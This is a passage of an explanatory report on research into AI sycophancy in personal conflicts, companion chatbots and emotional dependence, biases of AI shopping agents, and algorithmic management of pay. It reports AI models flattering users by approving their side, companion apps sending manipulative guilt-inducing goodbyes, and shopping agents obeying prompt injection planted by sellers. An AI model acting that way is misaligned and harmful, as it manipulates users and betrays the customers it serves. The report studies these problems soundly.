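| Imagined conflict, second experiment | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real conflict | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

The effects were smaller for real conflicts, where people presumably had firmer views. On seven-point scales, approval raised participants' belief that they were in the right by about one point and lowered their willingness to apologise or make amends by about half a point. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval.

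People preferred the model that agreed with them. They rated its replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted it 6% to 9% more and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. Some called it "objective" or "fair". Making the replies warmer or more neutral did not change how people judged the conflict, and neither did telling them that the advice came from a person. Knowing that the advice came from an AI did little to protect people from its influence, as with the warnings about flattery described earlier.

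The experiments had no neutral adviser, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. The results therefore cannot show how much of the difference came from approval making people more stubborn and how much from disapproval making them more apologetic. This matters most for the real conflicts, since some participants may have been in the right. Disapproving replies, given regardless of who was at fault, could have led those people to make apologies they did not owe. The approving replies also gave less attention to the other person's point of view, so an assistant might do better to present that view and let the user decide.

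### A month with a friendlier or colder chatbot

Emotional reliance takes longer to develop than a changed opinion, so researchers have to follow people for weeks or months. Survey estimates of how many people are at risk differ. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026) cites surveys in which 70.5% of people internationally had used AI for emotional support and 72% of American teenagers had tried an AI companion. In a representative sample of UK adults, 33% had turned to AI for company, social contact or emotional support in the previous year, but only 8% did so every week. Most of them used general assistants such as ChatGPT, so studying only companion apps would miss a lot of this use.

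The British figures come from Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. Their trial tested what happens when a chatbot behaves more like a friend. They identified a pattern in the internal calculations of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B model that corresponds to behaviour such as joking, claiming to have feelings and showing personal interest in the user. Adding this pattern to the model's calculations made it friendlier and subtracting it made it colder, without any change to its instructions. A multiplier, λ, set the strength, from −1 for the coldest version to +1 for the friendliest.

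The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 people to one of five versions of the chatbot and to either emotional or political topics. Participants talked to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. After the first session, people rated the friendlier versions 11 points higher on a 100-point scale of engagement than the colder ones, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. The friendlier versions also lifted people's mood slightly more after each conversation, and this advantage faded too.

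At the end of the month, people who had used the friendlier versions had no better emotional or social health than those who had used the colder ones. The estimated difference in emotional health was zero, with a confidence interval of 0.05 standard deviations either way, which rules out all but a tiny average effect. People who discussed emotional topics had slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics. But those who discussed emotional topics did about as well as a separate group who had talked to the chatbot only once, which suggests that the emotional conversations were unhelpful rather than harmful. However, the researchers did not randomly assign people between the month-long and single-conversation groups.

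Participants became more attached to the chatbot even as they found it less appealing. People with the friendlier versions felt sadder when conversations ended and were more interested in having an AI companion in future. Across all versions, 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which Kirk and colleagues interpret as a sign of dependence. They estimate that one more person would show this pattern for every 23 people given a friendlier version instead of a colder one. The pattern is based on changes in survey answers over a month, so it is much weaker evidence of dependence than a clinical diagnosis.

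People liked a moderately friendly version best, at a λ of 0.5. The researchers estimate that the typical model released in 2025 behaved like their model at a λ of 0.28, and found that models had been getting friendlier since 2023. Developers who rely on ratings of single conversations will overestimate how much people will enjoy a friendly assistant after a month.

### Trials with and without a chatbot

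Kirk and colleagues mainly compared one chatbot with another. Guingrich and Graziano (2025) included a group that was not assigned a chatbot in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*. They randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either talking to Replika, a popular companion app, or playing word games such as Wordle. Among the 155 who finished, there was no significant difference in loneliness or social health between the two groups.

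The chatbot was also less habit-forming than the games. In a survey four weeks after the trial, 22% of the chatbot group said they had kept using Replika, while 62% of the games group said they had kept playing. This is reassuring about people who try a companion because a researcher asks them to, but less informative about people who seek one out. The trial also had fewer than 80 people in each group, so it could reliably detect only differences in loneliness of about 0.45 standard deviations or more.

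Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI ran a larger trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025). They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and randomly assigned them to text or one of two voice versions, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. On average, participants became slightly less lonely but spent slightly less time socialising. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so both changes might have had other causes, such as holidays or the time of year.

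People who used ChatGPT for longer each day were lonelier at the end of the month, socialised less and were more emotionally dependent on it, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. But participants chose how long to talk beyond the required minimum, so something else, such as a break-up during the month, could have made them both lonelier and more talkative. The comparison between topics is better evidence because the researchers assigned them at random. People assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier, but less dependent on the chatbot, than those who chose their own.

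### Whether companions replace other people

The best evidence on longer use comes from people who had already chosen a companion. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Those who were using chatbots more intensively at the second survey, or confiding in them more, spent less time with other people in person. People who spent less time with others had lower well-being.

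The links were weak. People who used chatbots one standard deviation more intensively spent, on average, 0.17 standard deviations less time with others. A difference of one standard deviation in that time was associated with a difference of about 0.14 standard deviations in well-being. Multiplying the two figures gives an estimated effect of chatbot use on well-being, through less time with others, of only about 0.02 standard deviations.

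It is also unclear whether chatbot use or less time with other people came first. Zhang and colleagues measured time with other people only in the second survey, so they could not check whether it had fallen. Some people may have seen less of their friends because they were talking to a chatbot, while others may have turned to a chatbot after a friend moved away.

Drop-out adds to the uncertainty, since 63% of the original participants did not take the second survey. Most of the loss had an ordinary cause, as about 60% of the original group had left the recruitment website. But those who returned had started with lower well-being and less intensive chatbot use than those who did not. The researchers adjusted for such differences, but this helps only if they measured the differences that matter.

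If AI companions replace human contact, they also affect people who don't use them. Zhang and colleagues point out that someone who spends an evening with a chatbot is unavailable to their friends. This could increase atomisation even if the chatbot kept its users from feeling lonely, because people often learn from friends how a landlord or employer has treated others.

### Evidence that a chatbot can reduce loneliness

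Some chatbots may bring people closer to others. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested Flourish, a well-being app whose chatbot suggests activities such as paying someone a compliment. The study randomly assigned 486 American students to use the app for six weeks or join a waiting list. Loneliness fell in both groups as the term went on, but faster among students with the app. App users also reported more positive feelings and a stronger sense of belonging, while depression, anxiety and stress did not change significantly.

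The gains were small, and none of these trends would remain statistically significant after a strict correction for testing eight main outcomes. Students on the waiting list knew they had not been given the app, which may have affected their answers. The researchers think the app's emphasis on contact with other people helped reduce loneliness. If so, the result is weak evidence about companions that encourage people to keep talking to them.

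Many companion apps try to keep users talking when they say goodbye. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) examined how popular apps replied to a goodbye after a four-message exchange. On average, 37.4% of the replies were manipulative. Some made the user feel guilty or hinted at what they would miss, and others implied that the user was leaving too soon or that the chatbot needed them. Flourish, which the study also tested, gave no such replies. The percentage doesn't measure how often these replies kept people talking.

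The studies of longer use differ in what they compared, how many people stayed and who carried them out.

| Study | Comparison | Participants who stayed | Authors' links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | Friendlier and colder versions of one model | 89% | Include the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford |
| Guingrich and Graziano | Replika and word games | 85% | Princeton; no competing interests declared |
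| Fang and colleagues | Versions of ChatGPT | 981 in the final sample | Four of the 11 worked at OpenAI |
| Zhang and colleagues | Heavier and lighter users, not randomly assigned | 37% | Universities |
| Cachia and colleagues | Flourish and a waiting list | 66% completed every survey | Two of the six worked for the app's maker; a third held shares in it |

The shareholder, Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School, also worked on the study of goodbyes, which presents Flourish as the exception. The most favourable evidence in the table therefore comes from people who could profit from it. That does not make either result wrong, and the team behind the student trial published its data and code, but an independent team should repeat the trial. It could give one group the app and another a printed list of the same suggestions for contacting people, to find out whether the chatbot adds anything.

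## Checking purchases and bargains made by AI agents

When an AI agent makes a purchase, the customer may see little more than a receipt. An auditor has to retrace the steps that led to the purchase and find out what the customer could have seen or stopped at each one.

Companies already sell agents that buy things. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* describes Amazon's Buy for Me, which orders from outside merchants at a customer's request, and Meta's Muse, which makes purchases once the customer approves. Amazon shows its customers more than 100 million products from over 400,000 outside merchants. Tens of millions of those products are eligible for Buy for Me, too many for anyone to check the agent's choice against them all.

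### From request to payment

Suppose Helen's broadband contract is ending again. This time she asks an agent to find a new one, bargain with the providers and sign up. Products differ in what they show, but an agent that asks for approval before paying might work like this:

| Step | What the agent does | What Helen can see | What she can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stating wishes | Asks what she needs and guesses the rest | Its questions, but perhaps not its guesses | Any mistake it shows her |
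| Search | Writes queries and reads listings | Little, unless it keeps a log she can open | Little, though she can name providers to include |
| Shortlist | Discards most of the contracts | The survivors, if it lists them | A poor shortlist, if she asks what it left out |
| Negotiation | Exchanges messages with providers or their agents | The final offer, and perhaps a transcript | Any offer above a limit she set beforehand |
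| Payment | Accepts an offer and pays | The price, provider and terms | The purchase |

Helen's veto is strongest at the last step, when the alternatives are already gone. She can refuse an obviously bad contract, but she wouldn't know to refuse one that costs £5 a month more than an offer she never saw.

Mistakes can also begin when an agent first learns what its user wants. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), an experiment in which agents traded people's belongings, one agent bought a man the same snowboard he already owned. It had only a short interview to work from, and he could not intervene. *The Coasean Singularity?*, by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, explains why some tasks are easier to delegate than others. Someone selling a house mainly cares about the price and the speed of the sale, while a buyer may care about dozens of things, including some they have never put into words.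 If an agent repeated Helen's wishes back to her and marked its own guesses, she could catch such errors before it searched.

### How agents choose from a list

An experiment first published in August 2025 tested how agents pick from a page of products. Researchers built a mock online shop and randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings and labels to measure the effect of each. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They often concentrated their purchases on a few products and ignored others entirely. Updating a model could change which products sold.

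A product's position on the page had a large effect on how often the agents chose it. Sonnet 4 chose one product 4.5% of the time when it was in the bottom right corner, and about five times as often when it was in the second or third column of the top row. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) cites the same experiment's finding that Sonnet 4 made 77% of its choices from the top half of the listings. No position was best for every model. When the researchers replaced the web page with a plain text list, Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 favoured the first item and Gemini 2.5 Flash the third. Telling the agents to ignore position did little to reduce the effect.

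Labels also affected which products the agents chose. A "Sponsored" tag lowered a product's chance of being chosen from 10% to 8–9%, while an "Overall Pick" badge from the shop raised it to 20–43%. A platform could therefore steer these agents far more effectively with its own badge than an advertiser could with a labelled ad.

Sellers could also influence the agents. The researchers had a second AI model rewrite one product's description to appeal to the buying agent without inventing features. On average, the product's market share rose by 2.7 percentage points with Sonnet 4, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. Three-quarters of the rewrites made no significant difference, but a few had very large effects. One mouse pad's share rose by 21.8 points with GPT-4.1.

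These effects do not measure how much customers lost. If two products are equally good, the agent's choice of the one in the top row matters a great deal to the sellers but hardly at all to the buyer. A clearer description might even help an agent choose well.

### Whether newer models shop better

Position bias seems to be weaker in stronger models. Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Does Rank Still Matter?*, compared five models with data on human shoppers over 7,000 sessions. The agents searched more widely than people did, and a low ranking deterred them less. They were least likely to inspect products in the middle of the list. Position affected their final choices mainly when they were set to reason briefly, so a model's bias could depend on how much computing the operator pays for.

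*Reliability without Validity* (2026) found a similar pattern when models judged pairs of written answers. It measured position bias as how far the win rate of the answer shown first was from 50%. Claude Opus 4.6 was off by 0.4 percentage points and the small model Qwen 3 8B by 19.2. The gap between the models gives auditors a reason to ask which model an agent uses, even though judging answers is a different task from shopping, because a company that gives its agent away has an incentive to run a cheap model.

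Claims about popularity remain a problem. In *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026), reordering the options changed Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy by only one or two percentage points. But adding claims such as "Sold 50k+ units" to shopping listings reduced accuracy by 18.5 to 24.5 points across all models tested. That test had correct answers, so the drop means the agents chose worse products, which the mock shop could not show.

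Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, worked out how to express such influence in money. They showed a model two closely matched products and added a sentence, such as "Recommended by audio experts", to one of them. They then raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time:

price-equivalent = the smallest price increase at which the model chooses the product no more than 50% of the time

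Six of the cues won at least 95% of the time at equal prices, so counting wins would make them look equally powerful, but their price-equivalents ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. If the same percentages applied to Helen's £792 contract, the weakest of these cues would be worth about £13 to the provider and the strongest about £169.

Part of that premium may be sensible, because a product that thousands of people bought may well be better. But sellers write these sentences, so an agent that cannot check them is relying on someone with an interest in the sale. Some cues added no information. The premium for "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" over "1 out of 10 buyers returns it" was one of the largest, although both describe the same return rate. Most of the models tested, including GPT-4o, are now old, so the method is more useful than the exact figures.

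Buecheler and colleagues also point out that averaging results across display orders can hide an agent's bias toward the first option. If an agent always picks the first option and the auditor shows each of two products first half the time, each product will win 50% of the comparisons, and the agent will appear to have no preference. The auditor should therefore report the results for each order separately as well as the average.

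### Why the first offer usually wins

An agent that bargains has to decide when to stop. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a simulated market at Microsoft in which agents for customers dealt with agents for restaurants or building contractors. They scored each purchase as

customer's benefit = value of the order × fit − price

where fit is 1 if the order met every requirement and 0 if it missed any. When the software handed the agents the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. Even when they had to search for themselves, the leading models did better than a rule of choosing the cheapest business with the right menu, because they also asked about things like parking.

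But the agents rarely compared offers. They accepted the first offer they received between 60% and 100% of the time, and almost never accepted the third. Bansal and colleagues estimate that answering first made a business 10 to 30 times as likely to make a sale, so businesses in such a market would gain more from replying faster than from improving their food. Increasing the number of search results from 3 to 100 also reduced customers' total benefit, by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Sonnet 4. Most of the agents contacted only a few businesses no matter how many they found.

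A simple calculation shows what this habit could cost. Suppose providers' offers to Helen are equally likely to fall anywhere between £30 and £40 a month. The lowest of n offers will average

30 + 10/(n + 1)

which is £35 for one offer and £32.50 for three. An agent that signs the first offer would cost her an average of £60 more over two years than one that waits for three. She could tell it to collect three offers before accepting any, and an auditor could check the log to see whether it did.

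Some businesses in the simulation cheated by inventing awards or reviews, or by using prompt injection, which means hiding instructions to the agent in text that it reads. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of this, while GPT-4o and two smaller models often sent their customers' money to these businesses. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, but the software is public, so it should be fairly easy to repeat the tests on an agent before its release.

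### Strong and weak agents in the same market

For Project Deal in December 2025, Anthropic gave 69 of its employees $100 each and had Claude interview them about what they wanted to buy and sell. Agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals in the company's Slack workspace without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees later met to exchange the goods.

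The company also ran three parallel markets whose deals would not be carried out. In two of the four markets, everyone had an agent based on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model, and nobody knew which model they had.

| Measure | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku |
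|---|---|
| Deals per person | About 2 more |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower |
| Chance of selling an item | 6.6 points higher (not significant) |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.2 points higher (not significant) |

The price differences are large for goods with a median price of $12. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, and Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. Anthropic reports an average price of $24.18 when Opus sold to Haiku, compared with $18.63 when both agents were Opus. Those averages may cover different goods, so the estimates in the table are better evidence.

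People with the weaker agent, Haiku, did not seem to notice. On a scale where 4 means fair to both sides, participants rated Haiku's deals 4.06 and Opus's 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in another, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku.

The rankings are weaker evidence than they appear. With 28 people, at least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the difference to be statistically significant. Even if 70% of such people prefer the stronger agent's results, a test this small has only about an even chance of showing it. Participants also ranked whole bundles of purchases and sales, so someone might reasonably have preferred a Haiku bundle that included a book they wanted. The fairness ratings are more informative, because a deal can seem fair to someone who does not know what a better agent would have got, and in an ordinary market the bike's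 owner would never hear about the $65.

Instructions did not make up for a weaker model. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on its chance of a sale, or on the final price after adjusting for higher asking prices. If that holds elsewhere, Helen could not make up for a weaker agent by telling it to bargain harder.

The participants were volunteers from an AI company, trading cheap goods with colleagues with money they had been given. No business was trying to exploit their agents, and both models came from Anthropic, which benefits if people believe its more expensive model bargains better. Although 46% said they would pay for a service like this, the public may be less keen. Auditors can still use the experiment's method of running the same request through several models and comparing the prices. A customer who learns that a better agent would have saved £60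 can then decide whether to pay for one.

### When platforms and sellers exploit the same bias

A platform controls where products appear, and sellers control how they describe them. Affonso simulated what happens when both learn by trial and error what makes an AI agent buy. He calls the result "vertical tacit collusion", because firms at different levels of the market end up exploiting customers together without agreeing to.

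The simulated platform could rank products by quality, by how much sellers paid, or by a mixture of the two. Consumers' gains from their purchases fell by 27.0% when only the platform learned. They rose by 9.6% when only sellers learned, because the sellers of better products earned more per sale and could spend more on their descriptions. These effects add up to a fall of 17.4%, but when both the platform and sellers learned, gains fell by 37.1%. The platform sold the positions that the agent favoured, and sellers' descriptions worked best in those positions.

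In a separate test with fixed ranking rules, sellers' tactics harmed consumers only when payment alone decided the ranking, and not even when it counted for two-thirds. A regulator might therefore achieve more by examining how a platform ranks products than by policing millions of product descriptions.

The size of the loss depends on how biased the agent is, and Affonso's was very biased. In his formula, listing a product first instead of in the middle multiplies its odds of selection by about 3.7 (e^1.3). Being the best of the six products instead of the worst multiplies them by only about 1.06. He chose these weights to match tests of 2025 models. When he removed the biases, the extra harm from joint learning almost disappeared. If the best current models are less sensitive to position, the simulation exaggerates the danger for people who use them.

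Shopping agents used by different people may share the same biases, because nearly all the products in the *2025 AI Agent Index* rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. Human shoppers differ in which tricks they fall for, but a seller who discovers how to influence one of these models could use the same method on a large part of the market.

### The economic case for agents

The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that transaction costs, such as the effort of finding prices, negotiating and enforcing contracts, shape how firms and markets are organised. Shahidi and colleagues argue that AI agents could do many of these tasks for very little money. An agent can request dozens of quotes at once, read every review and keep bargaining for months because it costs so little to run.

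The people who gain most from agents might be those who would otherwise not shop around. Suppose Helen expects to save £30 by comparing contracts, but it would take an evening she values at £40. She will sensibly stay with her old provider. If an agent can do the work for £1, she comes out £29 ahead and keeps her evening. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to help most where firms profit from customers' mistakes, such as choosing phone contracts that do not suit how they use their phones. Agents could also help people with deals they rarely make, such as buying a house, where they usually face professionals who make such deals every week.

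Easier transactions do not automatically help everyone. If applying for a job takes no effort, employers may receive so many applications that they struggle to find the right person. Firms may also make their prices harder to compare. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* shows in theory that even an agent that always picks the customer's best option can lead to higher prices. Without an agent, the shoppers in its model give too little weight to differences in quality, which forces sellers to keep prices down. An agent that gives quality its full weight can let sellers charge more.

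The case also assumes that agents are loyal to their users. Shahidi and colleagues, one of whom works for Amazon, write that consumers will want agents that are "capable, knowledgeable, and faithful", and admit that building them is an unsolved problem. They also expect rational agents to be unaffected by nudges and empty advertising. The agents in the experiments above were often less rational than that, and such weaknesses can cause an agent to fail its user even if its operator does not want to exploit anyone.

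Whether an agent serves its user's interests probably depends on who supplies it. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish "bring-your-own" agents, which users take from one shop to another, from "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform lends to its customers. A platform's agent may be easier to use and have better data, but it can favour the platform's own products or ignore cheaper ones elsewhere. The supplier of an independent agent has less reason to do this, but it may take commissions, and the platform can restrict the agent's access.

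A legal duty of loyalty might make the assumption more realistic, but an auditor can also test it. For Helen's contract, the auditor could give a platform's agent and an independent one the same request on the same day, then compare the total cost and terms of the offers they chose. A single difference might be due to chance, but if the platform's agent chose more expensive offers across several hundred requests, with no better service, customers would have good reason to use their own agent or to insist on seeing the rejected offers before they approve a payment.

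## Judging autonomy at work

Workers can seldom replace the software that manages them, because their employer chose it, whereas customers who distrust a platform's shopping agent may be able to use their own. Anyone evaluating a workplace therefore has to ask who controls each decision and what workers can do about it.

Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, monitor, evaluate or pay for work. For each decision in the checklist below, the evaluator should first record who sets the rule and who can change it, such as a supervisor, head office or a software supplier.

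| Decision | Can workers see it? | Can they refuse it? | Can they contest it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Do they know what a job involves before accepting it? | Can they decline it without getting worse jobs later? | Can someone change an unsuitable assignment in time? |
| Pace | Do they know the target and how the software measures it? | Can they slow down for safety or a break? | Can they correct a record that counts a delay as idleness? |
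| Pay | Can they work out in advance what a job will pay? | Can they turn down a low offer and still get work that day? | Can a person correct an underpayment? |
| Evaluation | Do they know which data affect their score? | Can they keep irrelevant data out of it? | Can they challenge a rating before it costs them work? |

Written policies are a poor guide to whether workers can refuse jobs. If workers may decline any job but get fewer offers afterwards, they are penalized for refusing. The evaluator should therefore compare the offers workers get after refusing a job with those they get after accepting one.

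The evaluator also has to ask whether workers can compare their experiences with each other, because people who can see, refuse and contest every decision may still have to bargain alone. To compare experiences, workers need to know who their colleagues are, have a way to talk that the employer does not monitor, and be free to discuss pay.

### From ride-hailing to ordinary workplaces

Min Kyung Lee and colleagues introduced the term "algorithmic management" in a 2015 study of Uber and Lyft drivers. They interviewed 21 drivers and read the online forums where drivers tried to work out how the apps allocated rides. The apps chose a driver for each passenger and tracked how many rides each driver accepted and each driver's passenger ratings. Some drivers avoided rides without openly refusing them, for example by parking among other drivers' cars so that the app would pick somebody else.

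Alex Rosenblat and Luke Stark argued in 2016 that Uber controlled drivers partly by withholding information from them. For example, drivers could refuse a ride, but they had to decide before they knew its destination, so they could not judge whether it was worth their time.

Similar methods have since spread to ordinary jobs, often through software that people don't usually think of as a manager. The Federation of American Scientists' *Move Algorithmic-Driven Pay and Scheduling Systems From Surveillance Pay to Fair Wages* describes scheduling, timekeeping and payroll programs that edit recorded hours, make automatic deductions and determine who qualifies for certain pay. An employee may notice only that their pay is lower than expected.

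The best international figures come from an Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers, as MindLounge's *Is the algorithm your boss?* (2026) explains. The results, published in 2025, show that 90% of firms in the United States used at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate staff, compared with an average of 79% across France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan. The OECD includes tools that only partly automate a manager's job, so a firm with a simple time tracker counts the same as one whose software runs every shift. The figures therefore measure how many firms use such tools, but give little indication of how much control the tools have.

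### How software sets pay for one person

The legal scholar Veena Dubal combined legal analysis with interviews of ride-hailing drivers. In *On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination*, Dubal (2023) argues that platforms pay people differently for the same work, using formulas that workers cannot see. She writes that firms may pay workers "as little as the system determines that they may be willing to accept" (quoted in Pixel Envy's *Algorithmic Wage Discrimination in the Gig Economy*).

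The process she describes could work like this:

1. The app records when a driver logs in, how long they wait, and which jobs they accept or reject.
2. Software estimates the lowest pay that the driver would accept for a particular trip.
3. It combines this estimate with demand and the number of drivers nearby to set an offer or a bonus.
4. The driver accepts or rejects the offer, and the software corrects its estimate.
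5. The next offer uses the corrected estimate.

Kala (2025) compares this to a seller who charges each customer the most they would pay. A simple example shows what a platform could gain. Suppose a passenger pays £25 for a trip, and the lowest pay that drivers would accept is spread evenly between £10 and £20. If the platform offers every driver the same amount, w, then

average profit per offer = (25 − w) × (w − 10)/10

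The first part is what the platform keeps from an accepted trip, and the second is the share of drivers who accept. Profit is highest when w is £17.50. At that level, three-quarters of drivers accept, and the platform makes about £5.63 per offer.

If the platform knew each driver's minimum, it would offer that amount. Average pay would fall to £15, every driver would accept, and profit would rise to £10 per offer. Passengers would also gain, because fewer drivers would turn them down. But no driver would earn more than the least they would work for, and those who most urgently needed money would earn the least. Real software can only estimate these minimums, and a platform can offer a rejected trip to someone else, so the platform's gain would be smaller in practice.

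There is little direct evidence of individually set pay. WFDD (2023) reports that two brothers opened their Uber apps in the same room and saw nearly identical jobs, but one was offered slightly more. They could only guess why, and a comparison of two drivers cannot rule out chance or an ordinary bonus. Uber's chief executive told investors in 2024 that the company was focusing on "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver". This confirms that Uber wants to match offers to drivers' behaviour, but not that it pays each driver the minimum.

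### The pay records of 258 Uber drivers

In *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) at Oxford University used data protection law to study Uber's pay. They worked with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that helps gig workers request the data that platforms hold on them, and analysed more than 1.5 million trips by 258 UK drivers between 2016 and 2024.

Uber used to base fares on time and distance and keep a fixed share, most recently 25%. In February 2023 it began introducing dynamic pricing, which sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip. Drivers' weekly statements also stopped showing fares, and Uber bars drivers from asking passengers what they paid.

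| Measure | Before dynamic pricing | After |
|---|---|---|
| Uber's share of the fare, mean | 25% | 25% |
| Uber's share of the fare, median | 25% | 29% |
| Drivers' hourly pay, counting waiting time | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Drivers' hourly pay, not counting waiting time | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Uber's revenue after driver pay, per hour of driving | £8.47 | £11.70 |

The hourly pay figures compare the year before the change with the year after, adjusted for inflation but not for costs such as fuel. The last row compares 2020–22 with 2023–24. Binns and colleagues do not say they adjusted this row for inflation, and UK retail prices rose by more than a quarter between those periods, so higher prices may explain much of the 38% increase.

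Because Uber took a larger share of expensive trips, it could keep more of the total fares while its average share per trip stayed the same. Suppose it takes 10% of a £10 fare and 40% of a £40 fare. Its average share per trip is 25%, but it keeps £17 of the £50, or 34%. Under the old rule of a flat 25%, it would have kept £12.50.

Of 114 drivers who worked throughout the two years, 93 earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more. Average hourly earnings across all 114 fell from £18.52 to £17.07. By Binns and colleagues' own figures, this 8% drop is smaller than the 14% drop in the full sample, although they describe it as larger. The discrepancy may arise because only the full-sample figures are adjusted for inflation.

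Drivers also lost the benefit of their experience for a time. The researchers trained statistical models to predict pay from over 60 facts about each trip, such as its length and time of day. A score of 1 meant perfect prediction, and a score below 0 was worse than always guessing the average. A model trained on 2021 trips scored 0.84 on 2022 trips, but one trained on 2022 trips scored −54 on 2023 trips. A model trained on 2023 trips then scored 0.89 on 2024 trips, so drivers could in principle learn the new pattern.

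That last score also bears on Dubal's argument, because if facts about the trip predict pay so well, there seems to be limited room for large differences in what drivers get for similar trips. Uber could still personalise which trips it offers each driver, and small differences in pay add up over a year. The study is good evidence that pay became harder to understand, but it did not test whether Uber pays individuals according to what they will accept.

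The evidence also does not prove that dynamic pricing caused the fall in pay. Drivers complained that Uber had recruited many more people, which would leave everyone waiting longer for work. The drivers who gave their data to a campaigning organisation may also have had worse experiences than most of Uber's roughly 100,000 UK drivers.

BBC's *Uber fares up despite driver income decline* reports that Uber called some of the study's claims "totally false" and did not recognise the figures. The company said that drivers see their potential earnings before they accept a trip and get a weekly breakdown of what they and Uber received, and that its average weekly share has been stable for several years. The study's mean of 25% is consistent with the claim about the average. But a driver who sees one offer can only decide whether to take it. The offer does not show what other drivers would get or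 what the passenger paid, and finding that out took hundreds of drivers, a non-profit and a team of researchers.

### Asking an assistant instead of a colleague

Assistants that employees choose to use may also change how they relate to one another, even if nobody uses the software to manage them. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, a field experiment at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble, 791 professionals spent a working day developing products for their own business units. Researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without generative AI. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side.

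People who worked alone with AI produced proposals about as good as those from pairs without it. In an earlier version of the study, released in 2025 with 776 participants, pairs without AI scored 0.24 standard deviations higher than people working alone without it. Individuals with AI scored 0.37 higher, and pairs with AI 0.39 higher. A colleague therefore added little to the average proposal of someone who already had AI.

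AI also supplied some of the expertise that people normally get from colleagues in other departments. Without AI, technical staff tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff commercial ones, while staff with AI produced more balanced proposals. Those using AI also reported more positive emotions. AI mainly improved the ideas people generated, and human judgement remained useful for choosing between them. Because the task lasted only one day, it could not measure what colleagues would have taught each other over a year.

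There is some evidence that staff now ask an AI assistant first. In 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers and interviewed 53. Many questions that once went to colleagues now went first to Claude, the company's assistant, and one person estimated that it received 80–90% of theirs. A senior employee was sad that junior staff came to them less often, but thought the junior staff were learning faster. About half of those interviewed saw no change in how their team worked together. People who work for an AI company are not typical, so these answers are evidence that such changes can happen in an office but don't establish how common they are.

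Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues estimated in 2024 that activity on Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions, fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release, relative to similar sites that ChatGPT was less likely to affect. When programmers ask an assistant instead, other people normally can't find and use the answer later, as they could on the forum.

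The effects on mentoring are uncertain. Junior staff may learn more from an assistant that is always available, although the programming experiments described earlier suggest they learn less if the assistant does the work for them. A mentor may also recommend them for promotion or warn them about a bad manager, but none of these studies measured such help.

Claims about how assistants affect solidarity and bargaining are still conjecture. A question to a colleague about the rota can turn into a conversation about who keeps getting the night shifts. If workers asked an assistant instead, they might take longer to discover a shared complaint. An employer that supplies the assistant might also be able to read what staff ask it about pay or unions. But an assistant can also explain employment law to people who cannot afford a lawyer and help them draft a joint claim. Researchers could investigate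 by giving an assistant to randomly chosen teams, then asking workers with and without it six months later whom they go to for help, what they know about colleagues' pay and shifts, and whether they have raised any complaint together.

### Whether software differs from a human boss

Some scholars think management by software is a new kind of power. A supervisor can watch only a few people at once, but software can monitor thousands and change each person's offers within minutes. Workers can also argue with a supervisor, who may know that a customer was rude or a road was closed. Binns and colleagues cite research describing algorithmic management as "depersonalised and disembodied commands".

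The opposing view is that managers have always used impersonal methods. Frederick Taylor timed workers with a stopwatch in the nineteenth century, and an assembly line sets the pace without workers having a say. Human bosses can also have favourites, and managers still decide what the software should reward. Binns and colleagues mention a study in which couriers for Wolt, a food delivery company, found its algorithmic management less harsh than Uber's. The rules a company adopts therefore seem to matter more than whether software applies them. Setting pay individually may be an exception, since workers then have no common rate to discuss or bargain over.

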